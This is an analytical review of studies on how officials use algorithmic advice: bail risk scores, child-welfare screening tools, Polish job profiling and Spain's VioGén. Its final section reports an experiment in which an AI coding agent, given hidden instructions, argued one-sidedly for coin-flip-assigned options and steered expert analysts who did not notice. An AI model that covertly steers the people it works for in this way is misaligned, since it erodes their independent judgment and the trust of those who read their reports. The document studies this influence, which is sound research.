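Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had followed the recommendation automatically. No case in the trial was decided this way, so they calculated a range of possible results. In the group without printouts, the recommendation would have imposed cash bail on 195 people to whom the commissioner gave signature bonds, and their behaviour is on record. It would have released 89 others from whom he demanded cash, and how they would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The range runs from the assumption most favourable to the recommendation, that all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, to the least favourable, that none would have.

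Even on favourable assumptions, automatically following the recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail. This is unsurprising, since the recommendation called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases and the commissioner imposed it in about 25 per cent. The county set the threshold for recommending cash bail when it wrote its local rule. A more lenient rule based on the same scores might have compared better, so the result is stronger evidence against the rule than against the scores.

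Whether the commissioner did better overall than automatic use of the recommendation depends on how bad needless bail is compared with a release that ends in a new arrest. For new crimes in general, the analysis clearly favours him only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad, and the result is ambiguous if the two mistakes are equally bad. For violent crime, it favours him even if needless bail is only about a third as bad. It does not favour automatic use of the recommendation at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's summary that replacing the judge with the score gives worse performance is therefore better supported for violent crime than for crime in general.

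In their October 2024 preprint, the researchers reported that Llama 3, a language model Meta had released that April, also did worse than the commissioner. It imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than he did in every subgroup they examined. But the test is poor evidence about what a current model would do with the full file. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and the researchers gave it only the inputs to the PSA, without the police account or the lawyers' arguments. Their prompt also asked for the decision before the explanation, so the model couldn't reason in writing before it answered.

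Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose results Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, reached almost the opposite conclusion about algorithms in a study of New York City judges. Cases were randomly assigned to judges, and lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed. The study used the behaviour of those people to estimate what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released. In simulations, a machine-learning model could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

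The two studies are compatible. The New York model was more sophisticated than the PSA, and the researchers could hold the number of people jailed constant, so a harsh local rule could not distort the comparison. They also found that judges had plenty of room to improve. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges. But the simulation assumed that the model's decisions would take effect, whereas the Wisconsin commissioner could set aside any recommendation and went against about a quarter of those he saw.

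### Why the effect faded in Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines the results using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges considerably changed the bail they set, but they released only slightly more people before trial and gradually drifted back towards their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose with the extra releases.

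Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the score's influence declined there too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias. The decline is the opposite of what happens when people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

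Anchoring alone does not easily explain the decline, because a score should influence a judge each time the judge sees it. Experience may explain it better, because judges, like researchers, see only some outcomes. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation may later learn that the defendant committed a robbery, but a judge who follows a harsh one never learns that the defendant would have behaved well if treated leniently. Judges can therefore learn from experience to distrust lenient advice, but seldom to distrust harsh advice. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it fits Kentucky, where the law pushed judges towards leniency.

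Some overrides in Virginia had a different cause. Judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk because young people reoffend more often. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act. A judge can accept that a young man is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence. An analysis that counted only reoffending would record this as under-reliance on the score, even though the judge may have predicted the risk correctly.

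Dane County has a milder version of the same problem. Wisconsin law lets a commissioner set cash bail only as high as needed to make the person return to court, and Hanson said he looked first at the score for missed court dates. Accuracy in predicting new crimes is therefore an imperfect measure of how well he did his job. But the score did not significantly improve his accuracy on missed court dates either, so this mismatch cannot explain the whole result.

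### Overrides and race

Judges' other aims are a less reassuring explanation for overrides when those overrides differ by defendants' race. Kentucky law made release without a cash payment the recommended default for defendants at low or moderate risk. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants also rated moderate risk. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the default more often, which widened the racial gap across the state.

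Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Virginia, departures from the score were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Both results resemble selective adherence, which did not appear in the experiment on Dutch civil servants. Ordinary discrimination could also explain them, as it could in the teacher-name test. Some of the gap could reflect evidence in the files that researchers did not have.

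Experiments give researchers more control than court records do. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment in which people predicted what defendants would do if released, and some of them were shown a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. The score raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants. However, the participants were lay people recruited online, who did not hear from lawyers or see the defendants in person. The experiment makes selective adherence a more plausible explanation of the court records, but it cannot show that judges behave this way.

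The Wisconsin trial found no significant effect on racial differences, but it did find a possible difference by sex. Judges gave signature bonds to 84 per cent of women when they had the score and 79 per cent when they did not. For men, the figures were 72 and 74 per cent. Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which is fair, since the sample included only 400 women and gaps of this size could easily be chance.

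### Judges who know something the score does not

The best argument for letting judges override a score is that they have information it lacks, such as a credible threat in the police account. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a 2023 working paper. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the unseen outcomes. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

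To find out what the better judges were doing, the researchers collected details that the algorithm had not used, including aggravating circumstances, home address and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these details helped a model predict the decisions of the better judges but not those of the worse ones. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether they will misbehave.

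This is evidence that private information can make overrides worthwhile, but only for judges who can tell which information matters. The evidence about how those judges do it is thin because it comes from about six people, a tenth of the 62 judges studied. To use the finding, a court would have to identify which of its own judges override well, which requires many cases per judge and a way to account for the unseen outcomes.

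Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at when risk scores help. Their analysis suggests showing them to judges only when both numerical scores are fairly high and the violence flag is present, although this would reduce errors by just 1 percentage point. Hanson paid little attention to that flag because he doubted that it distinguished people well.

None of these court studies compared the score with the same recommendation from a person. A pretrial officer who recommended cash bail in the same 36 per cent of cases might have changed just as few decisions. Dislike of algorithms is a poor explanation for Hanson's departures from the tool's recommendations, which occurred in about one case in four, because Hanson praised the tool.

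*Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in Utah, where judges make the first decision online from a written file. There is no live hearing, so no lawyer speaks before they decide. This removes some of the human advice that competes with the scores. If scores influence judges much more in Utah than in Dane County, the lawyers' arguments may have helped limit the scores' influence in Wisconsin.

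## Caseworkers who correct the score and caseworkers who almost never do

The Wisconsin commissioner went against about one recommendation in four. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, rejected their system's strongest recommendation about one time in three. Spanish police reportedly kept about 95 per cent of the risk ratings their software calculated for victims of domestic violence, and Polish job-centre clerks reportedly changed fewer than one result in a hundred. These rates count different things, so they don't rank how independently officials think. In Spain and Poland, officials also typed in many of the answers that produced the result.

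### A call, a score and a supervisor

When someone phones the Allegheny County hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The worker knows what the caller said and can search county records on the family, which include hundreds of items, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history. In August 2016 the county added the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Its two statistical models use the records to predict whether each child will be taken from home and whether someone will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the family.

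If a child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still close the call if a supervisor agrees.

For a time, the tool showed some wrong scores because database queries returned zeros instead of real information about families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers follow a score blindly. They recalculated the scores with the right information and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

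Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have suggested. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of cases where the score was too low, and in about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' findings suggest these were good decisions. They opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

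Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory on the screen and 57 per cent of those mislabelled as mandatory. A family whose score should have been 17 may still have needed a visit, so the 57 per cent is not an error rate. But the workers avoided omission errors more clearly than commission errors. One likely reason is that a worker who opened the records could see a history that the score had missed. Another is that visiting a family needlessly is usually a less serious mistake than leaving a child in danger.

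A worker who ignored the score would also have made the right decision in many of these cases, so correcting for the fault does not prove that workers weighed the score well. But they did change their behaviour when the tool arrived. Among families whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent.

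The cause of that rise is unclear. Workers investigated these high-risk families about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If seeing a high number had caused the rise, hiding it should have reversed some of the rise. The tool's arrival may have made workers pay more attention to family history in general, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to reveal a difference.

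De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Someone hired later might not have the same habit of searching the records. The county has since fixed the fault.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny's workers made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. County staff then sent the researchers better data, and they published corrected figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

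| Share of children sent for investigation | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap between the workers' investigation rates for Black and white children barely changed when the county introduced the tool. When the researchers say that workers reduced the tool's disparity, they are comparing real decisions with a rule the county never used. Under that rule, the county would have investigated every child with a high score, or 58 per cent of all the children, which is more than the workers investigated. Under a stricter rule covering only the mandatory cases, it would have investigated 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 points, which is still wider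 than the workers' own.

A wider gap doesn't prove that decisions are worse, since children's needs may differ between the groups. The original analysis found that the tool alone would have been more accurate (51.0 per cent) than the workers using it (46.5 per cent). With the corrected data, the workers were slightly more accurate (50.4 per cent) than the tool (48.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also object to the accuracy measure because it scores workers on predicting the outcomes the tool is designed to predict, which is not what workers are trying to do.

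### Fewer injuries without more agreement

A trial in one large Colorado county provides better evidence on whether such a tool helps children. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned families to have a score available or not, and kept each family in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The results here come from the paper's February 2026 version.

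Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. After a team member read out the new allegation, another usually looked up each child's score, again from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years, mostly from the family's history with child protection. The calculation left out the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score or justify departing from it, but their notes recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

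Hospital admissions involving an injury fell by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. This result by itself is suggestive (p = 0.068), and a simple calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent interval from 43 per cent fewer admissions to 2 per cent more. An index combining injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance but not the way of combining them.

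Much of the average improvement may come from a few children. Without the score, 1.5 per cent of children were in the worst-off hundredth of the whole sample on this index, compared with about 0.6 per cent with it. If the two groups were equal in size, that is roughly 35 children without the score and 15 with it. The 20 additional children could account for the whole average effect if their index values were typically about six standard deviations above the mean, and values in the worst-off hundredth ranged from 2.6 to 29. Preventing severe harm is the purpose of child protection, so this could be a large benefit, but another trial might easily find a smaller one.

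The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or high-scoring children more often. They investigated about 30 per cent of children, and this rate hardly varied with the score in either group. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no influence.

Having the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate at each level of risk. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had the score and 6 per cent when it did not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer later hospital visits related to harm if the team had the score.

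Grimon and Mills think the tool saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what was new in the allegation. The teams' notes modestly support this. When teams had the score, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to contain words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", and about 4 points more likely to mention siblings or custody. The improvement in children's health was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But no group in the trial had a colleague summarise the family's history, so the trial cannot show whether the workers needed an algorithm or just a good summary.

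The tool may also have reduced a racial gap. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. When they saw it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. The size of this change is very uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in the comparison may have had as few as 23. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the racial gap in workers' decisions stayed about the same after the tool was introduced.

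### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered answers from fixed lists. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a German internet research institute. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each piece of information was worth 0 to 8 points, and the resulting profile determined what help the person could apply for.

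According to HIIG, the system put 2 per cent of people in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

Clerks reportedly changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, but this figure is unconfirmed, so no conclusion about Poland should depend on the exact rate. If the figure is roughly right, the clerks were not accepting the results because they liked the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

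The system ended after Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the grounds that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group that studied statistics from 100 labour offices, had called for unemployed people to have a right to appeal against their profile. Without that right, offices would have learned about fewer of their mistakes.

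### Spain's risk levels

Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to help police protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer interviews the woman, consults other evidence and fills in a form about factors such as earlier attacks, threats and the man's jealousy. The software weights the answers, adds them up and assigns a risk level. Each level has its own set of police measures, from occasional checks to guarding the woman's home.

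Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the 95 per cent figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. The ministry has since revised the form and replaced the software, so the figure may not describe what officers do now.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, also gives two different versions of the figure. It reports in one passage that officers kept the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, and in another that 95 per cent of officers chose not to change it. Under the first version, a small group of specialists might have made most of the changes, or every officer might have changed one score in twenty.

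More importantly, officers could only raise the risk level. Suppose an officer thinks that 5 per cent of scores are too low and another 10 per cent are too high. She can raise the first group but can't lower the second. The records then show 95 per cent agreement, although she agreed with only 85 per cent of the scores.

Some women the system rated low risk have died. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who reported her husband in Madrid in 2022. Police accepted the low rating and sent her home without further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The article also says the system has reduced repeat attacks overall. Her death does not show whether the officers ignored evidence of greater danger or had no such evidence.

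Spain replaced the software with VioGén-2 in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025), from the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory. In mid-2025, new police rules in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, abolished the lowest rating, "no appreciable risk", partly because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. Officers can still raise a rating but not lower it. Madrid's regional government has called for a review of the new system's risk protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating.

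### Why agreement alone reveals so little

In Spain and Poland, as in Wisconsin, officials would have agreed with some results without seeing them. Suppose that officials agree with a share A of scores after seeing them, and would have agreed with a share a anyway. If seeing the score never makes them reject a result they would have chosen by themselves, the share of disagreements in which they give way is

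(A − a) / (1 − a)

With 95 per cent agreement, the answer depends almost entirely on what officials would have done without the score.

| Agreement without seeing the score | Disagreements in which officials give way |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 60% | 88% |

In the Wisconsin trial, seeing the recommendation raised the commissioner's agreement with it from 70 to 76 per cent, so the commissioner switched to agreeing in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Nobody has published how often officials in Spain or Poland agree with the score when they haven't seen it.

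Agreement with the score may have been high in both countries because officials supplied many of the answers used to calculate it. A Spanish officer who ticks boxes for death threats, weapons and extreme jealousy probably already considers the case dangerous. In Colorado, by contrast, the score left out the new allegation, so workers had important information it lacked and more reason to disagree.

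Officials who enter the data can also change a result without overriding it. A Polish clerk who thought a profile was wrong could have gone back and chosen a different one of the 22 obstacles. Spain's current rules tell officers to complete the form as often as necessary before sending the final police report to the court, and only the last version counts. The rule is meant to let officers add information, but an officer who thinks a rating is too low could also reconsider a doubtful answer. The records would show the new rating as the system's own. Nobody knows how often officials in either country did this.

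### Five explanations for near-total agreement

If the system is right more often than the official, and the official has no information that the system lacks, keeping every score is sensible. In a 2017 study, VioGén's developers found that between 66 and 80 per cent of the time, it ranked a woman who was attacked again as higher risk than one who was not. That is much better than guessing, but not accurate enough to make an interview with the woman irrelevant.

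VioGén's early ratings seem to have been much less informative about killings. AlgorithmWatch describes a leaked document from Spain's judicial council showing that 14 of 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker (93 per cent) were in the two lowest risk categories. In 2015, 94 per cent of all active cases were in those categories, according to official figures in the Eticas audit. On these figures, the women who died were about as likely as anyone else to have a low rating. Fifteen deaths is a small sample, and police protection may have saved women with higher ratings, which would make the system look worse than it was. The form at that time was also designed to predict new assaults, not killings. In 2019 the ministry added a separate calculation for the risk of homicide.

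Accuracy is harder to judge in Poland. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that outsiders often cannot tell whether the designers of such algorithms used sound statistics or reliable data, because access to the algorithms is restricted.

Eticas concludes from the 95 per cent figure that officers were delegating their judgment to the system, which would be automation bias. That may be true, but the figure does not show whether the officers had evidence against the scores they kept. The Polish job centres' low opinion of profiling does not rule out automation bias, because Skitka's students underrated their computer aid and still failed to check it.

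An overloaded officer may keep a score she doubts because she has no time to investigate further. Eticas cites a 2020 study by Estévez Mendoza in which officers relied more on automatic ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. A shortage of time could explain this, but so could the pandemic's changes to people's home lives and to how police worked.

Raising a rating also creates more work. Under the 2025 rules, police must reassess a medium-risk case within 30 days and a high-risk case within seven, and the protective measures for each level are compulsory. An officer who believes that a woman is in greater danger may hesitate to raise the rating because the police unit cannot provide the required protection. The officer would then be rationing protection, which a better understanding of algorithms would not change.

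Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* ("The algorithmic state and the abdication of human judgement"), argues that Spanish officials who contradict a system must write detailed reports justifying their decision, while those who accept its output need not. He bases this on legal and institutional documents and did not measure what officials do. The current VioGén rules let officers raise a rating when they judge that signs the form does not capture make it necessary. In practice, police units may expect more paperwork than these rules require.

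Requiring an extra step to override a score does not always produce near-total agreement with it. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with the mandatory label, yet they closed about a third of these calls. A supervisor who often approves such requests is a much smaller obstacle than one who treats each as a sign of poor judgment, so how hard it is to override a score depends on more than the written rule.

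Martínez Cristóbal also argues that an official who overrides a system is blamed if something goes wrong, while one who follows it can call a bad result a statistical error. One of his examples is an official who lowers a violent man's risk level before the man attacks again. But VioGén's rules let officers raise a rating, not lower it, and an officer who raises one is unlikely to be blamed for protecting a woman too well. If officers cared only about avoiding blame, they should have raised ratings often. Fear of blame is therefore a weak explanation for the Spanish figure, unless officers also worried about answering to their superiors for using scarce resources.

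It might explain more in Poland, where a clerk who moved someone to a more generous profile may have had to defend the cost, but there is no direct evidence of this.

The most plausible explanation for the high agreement in Spain is that officers' own answers made many ratings unsurprising, the rules blocked one kind of disagreement, and raising a rating created work. Automation bias may explain some of the remaining agreement, but agreement could reach 95 per cent without it.

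### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about when officials should start to override more.

| Main cause of agreement | What records or a trial should show |
|---|---|
| Accurate scores | Officials keep right scores but often change wrong ones when they have evidence against them |
| Automation bias | Officials keep wrong scores despite contrary evidence and enough time to read it, and would more often reject the same rating from a colleague |
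| Too little time | Overrides increase when an office randomly gives some officials fewer cases |
| Duty to justify | Overrides increase when the office removes the paperwork or approval |
| Fear of blame | Overrides increase when managers promise to share responsibility for them |

Allegheny County's records could help show how the duty to justify affects decisions. Families with removal scores of 17 and 18 should be very similar, but closing a call requires a supervisor's approval only for those with a score of 18. A sudden jump in investigations at 18 would show the combined effect of the approval rule and the mandatory label. To separate the two, the county would have to keep the label and drop the approval requirement for some randomly chosen calls.

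Wrong scores are harder to study because an agency cannot ethically give police a false rating for a woman in danger. It could use closed cases in training exercises, or analyse a fault like Allegheny's after it happens. Outcomes alone would not identify the wrong scores, because police protection may prevent an attack and make a correct high rating look wrong.

The missing number in the agreement formula would be much easier to collect. Officers could enter their own risk rating after the interview, before the software displays its result, and comparing the two would show how often they defer to the software. Spain's police had made more than 7.1 million VioGén assessments by January 2025. If officers had done this in one assessment in a hundred, the ministry would have about 71,000 independent ratings to compare with the system's.

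## Policy analysis with chatbots and AI agents

A Spanish police officer who receives a VioGén rating has to judge for herself whether it makes sense. An official who asks a chatbot whether to extend a job-training scheme gets an argument along with the answer, and a reply if she objects. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can give her a finished evaluation with code, tables and a recommendation.

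Reasons should make advice easier to check, because an official can test an argument in ways that she can't test a bare score of 9 out of 10. But a fluent argument can also persuade her of a weak conclusion, and a finished analysis depends on choices she may never see. Nesta, a British innovation charity, found such choices when it tested an AI agent as a data analyst. Given the same survey question, the agent always estimated effects for individuals when it worked in the programming language R, and estimated effects for the whole population when it worked in Python. Neither choice is wrong, but they answer different questions, and the agent's choice depended on which software is popular in each language.

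In another of Nesta's tests, different modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100 per cent. Nesta's own analysts had concluded that the data violated core assumptions of the method, but none of the agent's runs did. An official who received only one run would not have been warned of either problem.

### An agent with a randomly assigned opinion

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far such an agent can steer the expert nominally in charge. Anthropic, which makes the agent, published the trial in October 2026. The participants were 50 professional analysts who specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed. They were not public officials, but government analysts routinely do the same task.

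Each analyst spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate a subsidised advisory service for farms in a fictional cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every member or discontinue it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray"), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board would continue the service only if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent.

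The data did not determine how to do the evaluation, so each analyst faced choices before making the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces those choices.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms | Compare how farms changed over time |
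| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards, and the analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ["Professionals follow the agent without noticing"], 2026).

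Analysts chose the agent's option in 86 per cent of the four analytical decisions. The agent's lean was set by coin flip, so an analyst who ignored it would have matched it half the time. Against that baseline, the lean changed about 72 per cent of the choices that would otherwise have gone against it. No such baseline is available for the officials in Spain and Poland.

Most of these analysts probably had no firm opinion to abandon. In 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and in 39 per cent the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. This resembles anchoring, except that the agent also gives the analyst an argument for the anchor.

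However, analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with about 7 per cent when it agreed. These figures probably come from fewer than 50 of the 200 decisions, since the agent usually gave its advice first, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect analysts from the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, and all the participants were new to the subject of farming. An agricultural economist in a ministry might have had stronger views on how to measure a harvest.

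### From method to recommendation

The agent's effect on the final recommendation is less certain. Analysts recommended a policy 17 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). Those two figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −1 to 35 points. The agent may also have led analysts to recommend policies that their own estimates contradicted. They did so 23 points more often when the agent favoured such a policy, but the evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.110).

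The earlier choices may have mattered more than anything the agent wrote about the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. The 82 per cent figure could well be lower in a repeat, because the analysis covered only 50 people spread over 16 possible combinations of coin flips.

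Suppose the advisory service raises a farm's yield per hectare by 5 per cent but also leads the farmer to spend 3 per cent more on seed and fertiliser. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2 per cent. An analyst who uses yield per hectare finds an effect above the board's threshold and recommends offering the service to everyone. If the same analyst uses yield per unit of cost, the effect is below the threshold and the analyst recommends ending the service, yet a reviewer would find no mistakes in either report.

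An ordinary agent is not randomly assigned a position, but it can still favour some options. Herdagdelen and colleagues also ran an agent without an assigned position, and KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. It may not argue for them as hard as an agent assigned to do so, so the 86 per cent figure could overstate its influence. But it would favour the same options for everyone who used it. Suppose analysts in ten ministries would otherwise split evenly over how to measure productivity. If they all used this agent and followed it as often as the trial's participants did, eight or nine of the ten would choose the same measure, and readers of their reports would take this for independent agreement.

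Officials can narrow the agent's choices by stating the question precisely. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, a study from August 2026, gave AI agents the same medical evidence but changed what the patients had supposedly been exposed to, such as a vaccine or alcohol. The label affected the agents' choice of analysis. In another version, the prompt specified the effect to estimate and identified the variables measured after the exposure. With this guidance, one model's results for the vaccine moved closer to its results for the other labels. However, an official has to know the right analysis to give such guidance, and many people want the agent to work that out for them.

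According to IT之家, 55 per cent of analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The study randomised which way the agent leaned but not who used one, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result. But the difference is large, and a ministry that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might get analyses that were more independent but more often flawed.

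A smaller study had less favourable results. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into pieces and checked the agent's work, and they completed less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may have delegated more because they had no alternative. The participants' skills varied widely, whereas everyone in Anthropic's trial knew the method, which may explain why the agent's help was safer there.

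### Reasons borrowed from the agent

After the task, Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. Seventy-seven per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had an assigned position. KIberblick reports that analysts who followed the agent's lean every time were as sure of their recommendation as the rest.

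They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and it would be unfair to conclude that they were hiding something. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the argument that convinced her, without naming whoever suggested it. She might also leave out a colleague who gave her the idea over lunch.

People also misreport influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued properties after seeing listing prices that the researchers had altered. The prices influenced both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own professional judgment.

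The omission matters to a government even when it is unintentional. If a department required analysts to state how AI affected each recommendation, then judging by the trial, most of the statements would be sincere but would miss most of the influence. Turner draws a similar conclusion about asking people how much they relied on AI, and suggests that analysts should be able to explain how their conclusions would change under other choices. That is a better test, because an analyst who can't explain this learns that she doesn't know how much her report depends on the choices behind it.

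### Reliance without a right answer

An analyst who accepts the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare has not followed wrong advice, because both measures are defensible. These decisions therefore cannot be sorted into correct and incorrect reliance, unlike those in the studies with the simulated flight and the aircraft pictures. The 86 per cent figure measures the agent's influence, but it does not show automation bias, because no evidence contradicted the agent's choice. An analyst with no preference between two equally good options does no worse by accepting the agent's suggestion than by tossing a coin.

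The minister who reads the report may lose out, because she sees an experienced analyst's name on it and assumes that the analyst weighed the alternatives. If the company that built the agent, or a contractor who wrote its instructions, had a stake in the result, they could influence policy without any false statements. Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent made no false statements, but it influenced people by "making the case for only one option", a phrase KIberblick quotes from the paper. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

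No group in the trial received advice from a person, so the trial cannot show that analysts defer to an AI agent more than to a human colleague. A respected senior economist who spoke first and argued well might have persuaded just as many. Human analysts also have their own preferences. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes two groups of researchers whose reported findings fitted their prior beliefs, and argues that such beliefs can affect which analyses people try and which result they report. Without an agent, the evaluation of the farm service would still have depended on somebody's preferences. But human analysts' preferences differ, so readers who compare several reports have some chance of noticing their influence.

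*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge a chatbot's influence when there is no right answer. Its standard is the deliberative opinion poll, in which members of the public study and discuss an issue before giving their views. If a chatbot moves people in the direction that deliberation would have moved them, its influence is easier to defend. In a demonstration, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with language models. Choosing deliberation as the standard is itself a value judgment, and groups of citizens can be wrong. The standard is also designed for opinions about policy, not for choices such as how to weight farms.

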